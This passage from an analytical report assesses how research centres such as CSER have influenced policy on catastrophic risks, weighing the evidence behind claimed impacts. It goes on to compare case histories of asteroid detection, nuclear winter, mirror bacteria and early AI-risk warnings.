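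Ingram's "stepping stones" approach is for countries without nuclear weapons that want disarmament but cannot force it on the countries that have them. According to CSER, Ingram was running the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, when he formulated the approach in 2017 with Andrès Jato of the Swedish foreign ministry. *The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (Ingram, 2024) argues that most disarmament campaigns stress danger, ethics and legal duties but pay too little attention to why states value the weapons.

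The approach has five parts, which diplomats can repeat in a cycle:

1. They describe the future they would like, as a direction of travel and not as a fixed target.
2. They study the situation with people who disagree with them, including those who believe that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace.
3. They present proposals as invitations to talk, and welcome counter-proposals.
4. They look for an early, modest action, usually by a state with nuclear weapons.
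5. They review what happened and adapt.

One possible subject is launch under attack, the policy of firing missiles on warning that an enemy's missiles are on their way. Many people think this policy creates the greatest risk of a nuclear exchange caused by a false alarm. Governments can discuss it without first agreeing to give up their weapons.

Ingram also asks diplomats to treat some disagreements as tensions to manage. For example, openness about nuclear forces builds trust and makes misunderstandings less likely, but an aggressor who knows exactly what would trigger a response may feel safe doing anything short of it. Ambiguity leaves the aggressor unsure but raises the risk of misunderstanding. Officials who explain the advantages and drawbacks of both can have a useful conversation without changing their positions.

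Sixteen governments, known as the Stockholm Initiative, adopted the approach in June 2019. In an earlier summary paper, Ingram (2021) reports that by the end of 2021 their foreign ministers had met in Stockholm, Berlin, Amman and Madrid, and some states with nuclear weapons had responded warmly. This is a substantial outcome, because governments changed how they conducted their diplomacy, but Ingram cannot yet point to any resulting reduction in the danger. He writes that progress on disarmament "is not happening", that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons and that China is expanding its arsenal.

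That candour makes his account more credible, but the approach is hard to test. Ingram counts a counter-proposal as a success and expects dead ends, false starts and failures, so almost any result is consistent with his account. Evaluators could test the approach more fairly by naming a step in advance, such as a change in one country's launch policy within five years, and treating its absence as evidence against the approach. Ingram describes one clear disappointment. He and his colleagues ran unofficial talks on Iran's nuclear programme during the country's long stand-off with the United States, but both governments chose to strengthen their bargaining positions before negotiating seriously.

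### A standing group of researchers and officials

CSER also tried to build relationships before it had a particular proposal to promote. *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of 13 academics and 18 people from policy organisations. The group held an online workshop in October 2021 and met monthly from January to May 2022. In October 2022, 15 members and five guests attended a second workshop in Cambridge. The Templeton Foundation funded the wider programme from March 2020 to February 2023.

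Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues give three reasons why policymakers find research on global catastrophic risk especially hard to use. The field is young, so its researchers cannot claim very firm conclusions. Policymakers have not asked for the research, because these risks are not on their agendas. And governments already struggle with ordinary risks, so extreme ones add to the competition for attention. According to the 2024 guide, proposals do better when they match a clear scientific consensus, but the field is too young to have one on many of its questions.

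The group's most concrete idea was a chief risk officer in the office of the UN Secretary-General, who would spend 80% of their effort on preventing global catastrophes and 20% on limiting the damage. Members planned to write a one-page paper, look for supportive states such as Finland or South Korea, present the idea to a UN advisory board, and seek funding. They had thought about who would make the decision and how to reach them, which many recommendations leave out. The proposal was still a draft when the project ended.

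CSER says the group raised awareness of the risks outside universities, built trust between researchers and policy professionals, and gave more prominence to views from the Global South. The evidence comes mainly from the members. In July 2022 the organisers asked whether members had learned more about the subject, worked with one another or found the group useful in their jobs. Twenty of the 31 members replied, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. Favourable answers would show only that the members had benefited.

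CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* also says the group led to work with the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the Secretary-General's office. But the group included staff from both, and UNDRR was already on CSER's 2021 list of partners. CSER and some of its partners in the project later worked on a report for UNDRR and the International Science Council. This suggests that the relationships lasted, though they may have lasted without the group. CSER calls the interface "one tool among many" and says it would be naive to expect such a group to solve complex global problems alone.

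### Other people's advice

Much of CSER's advice would be familiar to academics in other fields. In 2019 Oliver and Cairney published *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy*, a systematic review of advice to academics. They searched research databases and a selection of websites and journals, and included 86 texts, the oldest from 1971. Many were blogs, letters and opinion pieces. They condensed the advice into eight tips: do good research, make it relevant and readable, understand the policy process, be accessible, decide whether to be an advocate or an honest broker, build relationships, be entrepreneurial or find someone who is, and keep reflecting on whether the work is worthwhile.

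CSER's guide overlaps with most of this list, but it isn't independent confirmation. Rios Rojas and colleagues based their checklist partly on "one scientific paper", and Oliver and Cairney's review is the only journal article in their reading list. Some of the wording is also very close. One checklist item is whether a project includes "estimated probabilities of events, quantities or modelled parameters", and the review quotes an earlier paper's recommendation that academics "estimate probabilities of events, quantities or model parameters". Oliver and Cairney found that the texts they reviewed also often cited one another and sometimes used identical phrases, so a tip can appear in dozens of guides without anyone having tested it.

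Oliver and Cairney found few evaluations of whether any of these strategies work. They also found that the advice is inconsistent once it becomes specific. Some writers tell academics to persuade ministers with stories, while others warn that academics who engage in advocacy will lose their independence. Writers also tell academics to be both humble and authoritative, and to be simple without oversimplifying, but the two reviewers suspect that most people could not convincingly present themselves in all these ways.

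Oliver and Cairney differ most sharply from CSER's guide on joint work with policymakers. Rios Rojas and colleagues say that designing and producing research together "can be the best ways" to engage. Oliver and Cairney acknowledge that many people consider this the most promising approach, but point out that researchers give up some control over their questions and interpretations. Researchers may also look partisan, or become reluctant to criticise people they need to keep working with. These drawbacks are serious for research on catastrophic risk, because its most valuable finding may be that a government's own programme is dangerous.

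Their list of personal risks is also longer, and includes abuse, burnout and the loss of official positions. The British scientist David Nutt, for example, lost his advisory role after publicly criticising the government's drug policy. Women, people of colour and junior staff face greater risks, but a summary of the review published by UPEN, a network of UK universities, says most of the advice comes from high-status white men in rich countries who have good access and support. It adds that these writers tend to stress what individuals do and neglect the political environment they work in.

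According to the 2025 forum post on the "Milton Friedman model", researchers don't need strong credentials to get a meeting in Congress, whereas several of CSER's routes to influence depended on networks and established expertise. Both could be right, since congressional offices and the Cabinet Office may choose their visitors differently. Like CSER's account, the post was written by a practitioner and has some of the same weaknesses.

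### How far to trust the researchers' accounts

Rios Rojas and colleagues based their advice on engagements they considered successful, and one interview question asked why the engagement had gone well. This makes it hard to tell which steps mattered. Suppose 100 research groups each send a minister a briefing, and ten of the ministers act on it. Interviews with the ten successful groups would show that all ten had sent a briefing, so a guide based on them might strongly recommend briefings. The interviews would leave out the 90 groups that failed, and would not show whether groups that sent nothing did worse.

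CSER could have made a better comparison from its own experience, since it kept a spreadsheet of all its policy engagements. But in 2021 the authors were still recommending that the centre add a column for the final outcome. With that column filled in, they could have compared a proposal that the Cabinet Office took up with one it ignored.

The informants were also judging their own work. They know what they did and whom they met, so their descriptions of the process are probably reliable. They are less likely to know why an official made a decision, especially if the official politely avoided telling them that their advice had made no difference. The broker and the policymaker could have offered a more independent view, but both had ties to CSER and each spoke for only half an hour. The survey, interviews and focus group are not independent of one another either, since all three drew on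 staff of the same centre.

Other groups may not be able to copy what worked for CSER. It has the Cambridge name, and one of its founders, Martin Rees, sits in the House of Lords. Other groups may also work in different political systems. At the guide's launch, Ernesto Fernandez Polcuch, who headed UNESCO's office in Peru, pointed out that Latin America's presidential systems work differently from Western Europe's parliamentary systems, so researchers in Latin America need advice that fits their own context.

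Some of the guide's advice is sound anyway, because the reasons for it are obvious. Evidence that arrives after an inquiry closes is unlikely to affect the committee's report, and an official who misunderstands a probability may make a worse decision. The advice on persuasion needs stronger evidence. Emotional stories, scripted presentations and a few committed politicians may all help, but CSER's interviews cannot show whether they work better than a plain summary, an open discussion or a larger group of moderate supporters.

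## Impact claims submitted for assessment: the Cambridge case study

The University of Cambridge also submitted CSER's influence for outside assessment. Its case study for the 2021 REF, *Existential Risk*, claimed that CSER's research and lobbying had led governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential risk and to act against it. Universities have to list outside sources that support such claims, so readers can compare Cambridge's claims with its evidence. Some of the influence looks real, but the evidence is usually weaker than the claim.

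### How the REF grades a case study

Panels of academics and research users rate each case study from one star (modest impact) to four stars (outstanding impact), based on the impact's reach and significance. Reach is the number and variety of people or organisations affected, and significance is how much difference the impact made to them. For example, a law requiring every British laboratory to fill in one more form would have wide reach but little significance.

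REF 2029 also requires the research to have made a distinct and material contribution to the impact. Otherwise the case study gets no stars, however important the impact was. Advice to government counts only if the advice, or the researcher's appointment as an adviser, drew on the university's research. For example, if a philosopher used no research in persuading a minister to license laboratories, the university could not claim the resulting law as impact.

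REF 2021 required the research behind an impact claim to be at least two-star quality, but REF 2029 has dropped that condition. Universities now have up to 2,200 words to describe the research and its impact, and they can list up to ten supporting sources, at most five of them individuals. Research done solely by students does not count as the university's own. These rules date from December 2025. According to Ulster University's *REF 2029 Updated Guidance* (2025), the final version was due in autumn 2026.

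Panels judge the narrative as it stands. They don't follow links or look up references for extra evidence, and they see the supporting sources only if the case study is audited. The REF team audits a proportion of case studies, and panels can ask for others to be audited.

Impact will make up 25% of the overall assessment in 2029, according to the University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework*. A unit with between 10 and 20 full-time researchers submits two case studies, so each accounts for an eighth of its result. Funders use the results to allocate block grants for research, according to UoD Library's guide to the exercise. In England, the funding formula has paid four times as much for four-star work as for three-star work, and nothing for lower grades. Universities therefore have a good financial reason to make their case studies as impressive as possible.

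### Twelve sources

Cambridge listed twelve sources for CSER's case study, which fall into four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What Cambridge listed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonials (six) | Statements from the Future of Life Institute, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the parliamentary group's coordinator, Lord Bird, a Finnish professor and the Partnership on AI | Whether the witness knew why the decision was made, and had reasons to be generous |
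| Citations (one source, covering two reports) | Footnotes in a House of Lords report and in a report from a US public-private programme | Whether the cited work changed any recommendation |
| Attendance (two) | Web pages for two invitation-only events; the final report of a UN meeting | Whether anyone there changed their mind |
| Documents (three) | Two reports that CSER wrote for a foundation; CSER's advice to the European Commission; a papal encyclical | Whether the advice and the decision are connected |

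The testimonials vary in value because some witnesses were better placed than others to know how a decision was made. For example, Cambridge credited CSER with inspiring the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk, and cited a professor of international relations at Tampere University. This is probably Hiski Haukkala, whom CSER describes as a former foreign policy adviser to Finland's president, so he may well have known why the government wanted the report. However, the Global Priorities Project at Oxford published the report, so CSER was not the only British group that could claim to have influenced the Finns.

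Attendance is the weakest evidence. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Sam Hilton (weeatquince, 2025), who ran the parliamentary group's secretariat, complains that policy organisations often report meetings and newspaper mentions as impact when these are only evidence of work. By that standard, an invitation to a conference on deterrence is evidence of CSER's activity rather than its impact. Two of the three documents are also CSER's own outputs.

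### Who founded the parliamentary group?

An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) is a group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject they care about. These groups have no formal powers or funding, and they cover subjects from American football to zoos. Cambridge claimed that CSER researchers worked with politicians to create the APPG for Future Generations because a 2018 paper had recommended one. The group's coordinator testified that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research.

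Hilton gave a different account in a chapter of *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). According to Hilton, the founders were two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, who had CSER's support and spent the summer of 2017 looking for contacts in Parliament. CSER's own descriptions have changed.

| When | Account | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CSER, after the group's first meeting | CSER "supported the formation"; the idea came from three members of a student society |
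| 2018 | CSER, at the launch in Parliament | Cambridge students created it |
| 2020 | CSER, in a progress report | CSER founded it |
| 2021 | University of Cambridge, for the REF | CSER researchers created it with MPs and peers |
| 2021 | Hilton, in Cargill and John | Two students founded it with CSER's support |
| 2024 | Rios Rojas and colleagues | It began as a student initiative that CSER advised |

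CSER took the most credit in the progress report and the REF submission, where it had the most reason to. The 2024 chapter by Rios Rojas and colleagues gives both accounts of the group's origin. It quotes the REF claim that the team created the group, and two pages later describes a student initiative. A University of Cambridge web page also repeats the REF claim, so a reader could easily find it in three places and mistake it for three separate claims.

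Some of the disagreement is about who counts as a CSER researcher. Jones was a PhD student and a CSER affiliate when she co-wrote the paper, and CSER employed her from October 2019. The centre had helped set up the student society in 2016, and it hosted the new group's secretariat. Martin Rees, a CSER founder, became one of the group's officers. CSER can fairly claim a substantial contribution, but "created" overstates its role, because two students did much of the work and CSER itself gave them the credit at the time.

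The link to research is also weaker than it looks. The recommendation in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) was published in February 2018, about four months after the group had registered. An earlier version existed, since *All parties for tomorrow* (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, 2018) traced the group largely to a 2017 CSER research paper. But one of that paper's authors went to Parliament and carried out her own recommendation, and she might have done so without writing a paper. No politician decided to act from reading the paper alone.

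Cambridge also did not include this paper among the six research references in its case study. The work it did list on obligations to future generations is a 2019 philosophy article, published two years after the group began. Under the 2029 rule on student research, Cambridge might have to show that CSER's staff did more than supervise the paper.

### What became of the group

Cambridge said the group was already having an effect, citing its inquiry into long-term policymaking, its advice to civil servants and its mentions in parliamentary debates. The group never published the inquiry. Hilton writes that the near-final draft contains good interviews but now needs rewriting.

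Cambridge left out what Hilton considers the group's main early success. In spring 2020, the group successfully asked the House of Lords to set up a select committee on how the government assesses and manages risk. COVID-19 is an obvious rival explanation. The pandemic had just shown why such a committee might be useful, and the group had a proposal ready, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

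By December 2025, Hilton could see some results. The government had begun to assess some risks over five years instead of two, and it seemed to rely less on "reasonable worst-case" scenarios. The group had asked for both changes. However, the public risk register still left out very unlikely disasters such as a super-volcano eruption, and Hilton found no public change in the spending rules for long-term resilience.

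Hilton scored each of the group's successes on the importance of the policy change, the group's share of the outside work, and the probability that the change would not have happened without the group. For the committee and a related government promise to review risk assessment, Hilton lowered the importance from high to medium, and put the group's share at 50% and the probability at 67%. The other success was the Scottish government's plan for a future generations commissioner. Hilton cut the group's share of that from 95% to 45%, because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021, and lowered the plan's importance from medium to low.

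Hilton left the Scottish counterfactual at 95%, which is hard to accept if it refers to the current policy. Other organisations did more than half the work, so some of them might eventually have obtained a promise. The figure makes more sense for the original announcement in May 2021. All these numbers are one insider's judgements, but Hilton explains them and was willing to reduce them, which nobody had a reason to do in Cambridge's case study.

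The group was fragile. It grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021 on very little money, and by 2023 one person was running the secretariat. When she had to step away because of a family emergency in early 2024, the group lost its registration. It registered again in November 2025.

### The future generations bill

Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, became co-chair of the parliamentary group in February 2019 and then proposed a bill that would make public bodies plan for the long term. According to Cambridge, he confirmed that there would have been no campaign and no draft bill without CSER's work.

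Bird's other accounts credit Wales, which passed a similar law in 2015. In his chapter for Cargill and John, he describes the bill as "inspired by the Welsh example" and doesn't mention CSER. Big Issue reported that he had worked closely with Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner for future generations, for a year before he set out his plans for a bill. Even an article on the centre's own website, *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, describes the bill as modelled on the Welsh Act.

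Both accounts could be true, since Wales may have given Bird the idea and CSER may have provided people who could help him turn it into a bill at Westminster. The bill's contents offer a partial check. The duties on public bodies and the independent commissioner follow the Welsh Act. The joint committee of both Houses of Parliament cannot have come from Wales, whose parliament has only one chamber. Jones and colleagues had recommended a select committee on future generations as a longer-term aim. They also wanted the government to state the long-term risks of each new bill, a proposal similar to the impact assessments in Bird's bill.

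This is better evidence of CSER's influence than Bird's testimonial, because anyone can compare the two texts, but it is still inconclusive. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development had its own proposal for a House of Lords committee and described the joint committee as in many ways an extension of that idea. Jones and colleagues had also studied the Welsh commissioner, so some Welsh ideas may have reached Bird through them.

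Bird has put the bill forward in four sessions of Parliament. The first text, UK Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill* (2019), is dated 21 October 2019, shortly before a general election ended the session. UK Parliament (2020) lists a second text from January 2020, and in March the Green MP Caroline Lucas introduced a version in the Commons. Thomas (2020) pointed out in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* that the bill had sponsors from all the major parties but lacked government support, without which few bills pass.

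The third attempt got furthest but ran out of time in the Commons. The Lords passed the bill on 4 February 2022, according to FDSD's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022), and it reached the Commons on 8 February, according to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022). Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* dates its second reading there to 6 May, but the session had ended on 28 April, so MPs cannot have held that debate. UK Parliament's data list the bill as neither defeated nor withdrawn.

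Bird tried again in the next session, and the latest text of that attempt in UK Parliament's records is a Lords version from July 2022. None of the four attempts produced a law. Cambridge wrote its case study before the third attempt and claimed only a campaign and a draft. Those are outcomes, because Bird and other politicians did something new, but neither changed what public bodies had to do.

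### The European Commission and the Pope

Cambridge claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI, published in February 2020. It described two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group, and its supporting source was a copy of the advice. The advice is an output, from which an assessor can learn what CSER wanted but not whether the Commission followed any of it.

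There are other good explanations for the white paper. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in her first 100 days as the Commission's president, which explains why the paper was written and when. The expert group had 52 members and had already published ethics guidelines after a public consultation. To show a specific influence, Cambridge could have identified a passage that matched CSER's advice and was missing from earlier drafts. Dates for the advice would also have helped, because the Commission collected comments on the white paper after publishing it, and those could not have affected the text.

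The Vatican claim is more detailed. In May 2014 the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management board, co-organised a workshop on climate change and sustainability at the Vatican. Afterwards he spoke to Pope Francis and urged him to raise climate change in his speeches. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of four corresponding authors. Cambridge said the report "partly informed" *Laudato si'*, the Pope's letter to the Catholic Church on the environment, and cited the letter as evidence.

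The Pope signed the letter in May 2015, a month after the report appeared, so the report probably came too late to affect much of the text. The workshop and the conversation could have had more influence. But a Vatican spokesman had said in January 2014, four months before the workshop, that Francis was already drafting a document on ecology. Dasgupta may have improved its treatment of the science or made climate change more prominent, but he did not give the Pope the subject. So Cambridge's word "partly" is appropriate, though the letter alone cannot show how large that part was.

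### Malicious uses of AI

Cambridge's most interesting claim about a company concerns *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others. It surveyed how criminals, propagandists and hostile states might misuse AI. It also encouraged researchers to take more care over what they published and suggested that some work might need a risk assessment before publication. A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text, but released only a smaller version because of concerns about misuse. It released the full version in November 2019.

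According to Cambridge, OpenAI acted "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" and started a wider debate that changed behaviour across the AI community. OpenAI's action and its timing are consistent with this account.

But the report's 26 authors included Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Michael Page, who all worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, the lead author, was at Oxford when the report came out and had moved to OpenAI by the time of the GPT-2 decision. Clark, Amodei and Brundage also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement. They may have brought their concerns to the report rather than taken them from it, in which case OpenAI might have held back GPT-2 even without the report.

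The shared authorship doesn't rule out influence. Working with CSER and Oxford for a year could have turned Clark and Amodei's vague worries into a definite view about publication, which would be a case of co-production. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but the charter came out in April 2018, two months after the report, so it doesn't show whether the collaboration influenced OpenAI. An evaluator would need to know what Clark and Amodei thought about publication before they started the report, and who argued for what inside OpenAI in early 2019.

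Cambridge's evidence does not settle whether the report influenced OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. Its witness was a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits that CSER later worked with on publication norms. That person could describe the debate that followed GPT-2, but someone at OpenAI would have known more about the decision. Even a frank statement from OpenAI would have been hard to interpret, because the obvious people to ask there had co-written the report and would also have been assessing their own influence.

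The other evidence for the report is two citations and a list of people who admired it, including a UK minister and an Australian military commander. The House of Lords committee on AI cited the report in footnote 9, and the American programme cited it in footnote 3. Footnotes so early in a document usually support background material. The citations show that the report reached people who advise governments, which is an achievement for an academic publication, but Cambridge did not name a recommendation that either body changed because of it.

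### Does the exercise reward good stories?

Cambridge followed the conventions of the exercise. In 2015, King's College London and Digital Science analysed 6,679 case studies from the first REF and identified 3,709 different routes from research to impact. The universities' numerical evidence was so varied and inconsistent that the analysts doubted it could support robust standard measures. The obvious alternative is to have panels judge narratives, since panels can recognise kinds of influence that a standard measure would miss. NCCPE (2026), the UK's national centre for public engagement, found that about half of past case studies featured public engagement, although some academics feared that panels would mark it down.

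In narratives, though, good writing can be mistaken for good evidence. In *Writing impact case studies* (2020), Bella Reichard, Mark Reed and colleagues compared the language of high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from the first REF. The high-scoring ones described impacts more specifically and connected causes to effects more explicitly. They also tended to simplify causes and to express less uncertainty than academics usually do. These differences may partly reflect better evidence, since it is easier to write clearly about an impact that plainly happened. Still, a university that reads the study will probably conclude that expressing doubt lowers scores.

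CSER's case study fits the pattern. It makes several strong causal claims and hardly mentions rival explanations, even though the Welsh Act was well known and the report named its OpenAI authors. A more candid version would have credited the students, Wales and OpenAI's staff, and might well have scored lower. The REF asks universities to acknowledge other research that contributed to an impact, but that requirement doesn't cover a Welsh law or a student campaign, since neither is research.

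Universities also choose which case studies to submit, and the REF tells them to pick the strongest, so the failures are missing, as they are from CSER's guide. No one has to correct a claim that later looks doubtful. A university can resubmit a case study if the impact continues, or submit a different one if the impact fades, as it did with the unpublished inquiry.

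## Case histories: asteroids, nuclear winter, mirror bacteria and AI

Warnings that involved many people leave a wider record than a university's case study does, including statements by officials and opponents who had no obligation to the researchers. Four such warnings, about asteroids, nuclear winter, mirror bacteria and AI, have had very different results. Astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids near the Earth. The alarm over AI in September 2026 had led to company promises and draft bills, but no federal law, by early December.

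### Asteroids

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed in *Science* that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had measured iridium, which is scarce in the Earth's crust but more plentiful in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay dating from the extinction. At Gubbio in Italy, the clay held about 30 times as much iridium as the rock around it. An asteroid roughly 10 kilometres wide could have delivered that much, and its dust could have blocked enough sunlight to stop plants growing. The paper made no recommendation to governments.

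In 1981 the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, who had searched for asteroids from Palomar Observatory in California since 1973, led a NASA workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts. NASA never formally published the results. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. Congress then told NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects.

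The astronomer David Morrison chaired the group on detection. Its 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, recommended six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, at a total cost of about $300 million, they would find more than 90% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, the size at which the group expected an impact to harm the whole world.

The six telescopes were never funded. Then, in July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers around the world watched, and the House science committee asked NASA for a ten-year search plan. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-wide asteroids within a decade. In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020.

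Astronomers reached the goal set in 1998 about three years late, and about 31 years after the Alvarez paper. They missed the goal set in 2005, and by late 2025 had found slightly less than half of an estimated 25,000 objects of that size. Congress had set the deadline without paying for the search. In 2010 a National Academies committee pointed out that the $4 million a year then available was not enough. NEO Surveyor, the space telescope NASA is building for the search, will cost more than $1 billion and is expected to launch no earlier than 2027.

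Evaluators can roughly quantify the progress of the asteroid search, which is unusual in this field. An asteroid wider than a kilometre hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in an average century is about 1 in 5,000. Astronomers have found roughly 95% of these asteroids and calculated that none of them will hit in the next hundred years. If the missing 5% are no more dangerous than the rest, the remaining chance is about 1 in 100,000. The search lowered this estimate without changing any asteroid's orbit, but finding a dangerous asteroid early would give people time to try to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

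The Alvarez paper is only part of the explanation. Shoemaker's search began earlier, and Congress acted shortly after each of two events, the near miss of 1989 and the comet of 1994. The impact films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out the year NASA adopted its goal. The end of the Cold War also left weapons scientists looking for new work, and some promoted nuclear interceptors.

These events probably determined when politicians acted, but they don't explain the content of the goals, much of which came from researchers. Morrison's group had proposed finding 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and NASA adopted those numbers six years later. The figure of 140 metres came from a 2003 NASA study that compared the costs and benefits of several searches.

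### Nuclear winter

The impact hypothesis also influenced research on nuclear war. Four atmospheric scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, had calculated how long the dust from such an impact would stay in the air. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would produce vast amounts of smoke. Turco's team, joined by the astronomer Carl Sagan, then worked out how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate.

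They published their results in *Science* in December 1983. They found that smoke from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and cool continental interiors to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs set enough cities on fire. In a companion paper, biologists warned that human extinction was possible.

Sagan described the nuclear winter findings before the journal published them, in the 30 October issue of *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A large conference opened in Washington the next day. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan suggested that the danger threshold lay very roughly between 500 and 2,000 warheads and that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals below it.

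Other scientists thought Sagan was too certain. His team's model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had used a three-dimensional model, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder and that an apocalyptic nuclear winter was very unlikely. They still expected serious harm to food supplies. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt agriculture in much of Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to do so, and his reputation suffered again.

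Even so, the idea of nuclear winter reached the leaders of both superpowers. Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could have no winner, and he mentioned the summer snow after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that American and Russian models of nuclear winter were "a great stimulus to us" to act. The US and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties in 1987 and 1991, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

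Gorbachev made the decisions himself, so his testimony is better evidence than most of the statements Cambridge collected for the REF. But he was speaking many years later and had reason to describe his motives as moral. The Soviet economy was struggling, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident had shown the harm radiation could do. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had called for a way to make them obsolete in March 1983, months before Sagan's campaign.

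There is little sign of Sagan's proposal in the treaties. The 1991 agreement let each side keep 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, several times the highest total he proposed for both sides combined. In a 1985 report to Congress, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger drew the opposite conclusion from the same science, writing that nuclear winter strengthened the case for existing policy, including missile defence. Research on nuclear winter probably made some leaders more willing to disarm, but nobody can show that any particular warhead would still exist without it.

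Scientists revisited nuclear winter in 2007 with modern climate models. They found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet, though a group at Los Alamos later calculated that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Congress asked for an independent review, and in 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review committee found large gaps in knowledge about each step, from what would burn to who would go hungry, and recommended that government agencies compare their models systematically.

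The UN General Assembly also voted in December 2024 to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, so the claims in the *Science* paper are still being studied more than forty years after it was published. Britain, France and Russia opposed the panel. The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in 2025, and they began work that year on a report due in 2027.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it.

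In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. They wrote that nobody should try unless strong new evidence showed it was safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because such molecules may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

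Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had wanted to build it themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards a mirror cell but abandoned the aim after she learned of the risks. She was warning against her own line of research, so her warning was hard to dismiss as an outsider's fear of new technology. Most of the people she needed to persuade were colleagues.

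Biologists had done something similar before. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how geneticists in the early 1970s learned to join DNA from different species, then asked one another to postpone some of the experiments. As far as anyone can tell, everyone complied. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines, which became the basis of much American regulation. Critics have asked whether the biologists acted mainly to avoid stricter rules from outside. The biologists left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and only one bioethicist attended.

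Researchers concerned about mirror life had an opportunity in February 2025, when scientists gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting there. A number of them signed a call against creating mirror life. Further conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells the same year. An official international body thus took up the proposal about a year after the paper was published, whereas the asteroid researchers waited 18 years for NASA's goal.

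Neither the scientists' call nor the UNESCO recommendation is binding. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and complained that governments still had no plan. Scientists also disagree about which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that complete mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that restrictions could hold back useful chemistry.

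"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" drew much of the attention that mirror bacteria have received, because hardly anyone outside a few laboratories had heard of the danger before. It is harder to say what the paper prevented. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, no company's profits depended on one, and COVID-19 had recently made biological risk easier to imagine. The first hard test of the paper's influence will come when somebody can build a mirror bacterium and has a reason to do it.

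Sundaram argues that governance includes scientists' training, norms and sense of responsibility as well as laws. By that standard, Adamala's decision to stop working on mirror cells was already an effect on governance.

### AI before September 2026

Research on extinction risk from AI had no single founding discovery like the iridium layer. Bostrom and others developed the main arguments over two decades, and engineers later tested some of them on working systems. On 30 May 2023, newspapers reported a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war (Verma 2023, *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*, *Washington Post*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it (Kaste, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*).

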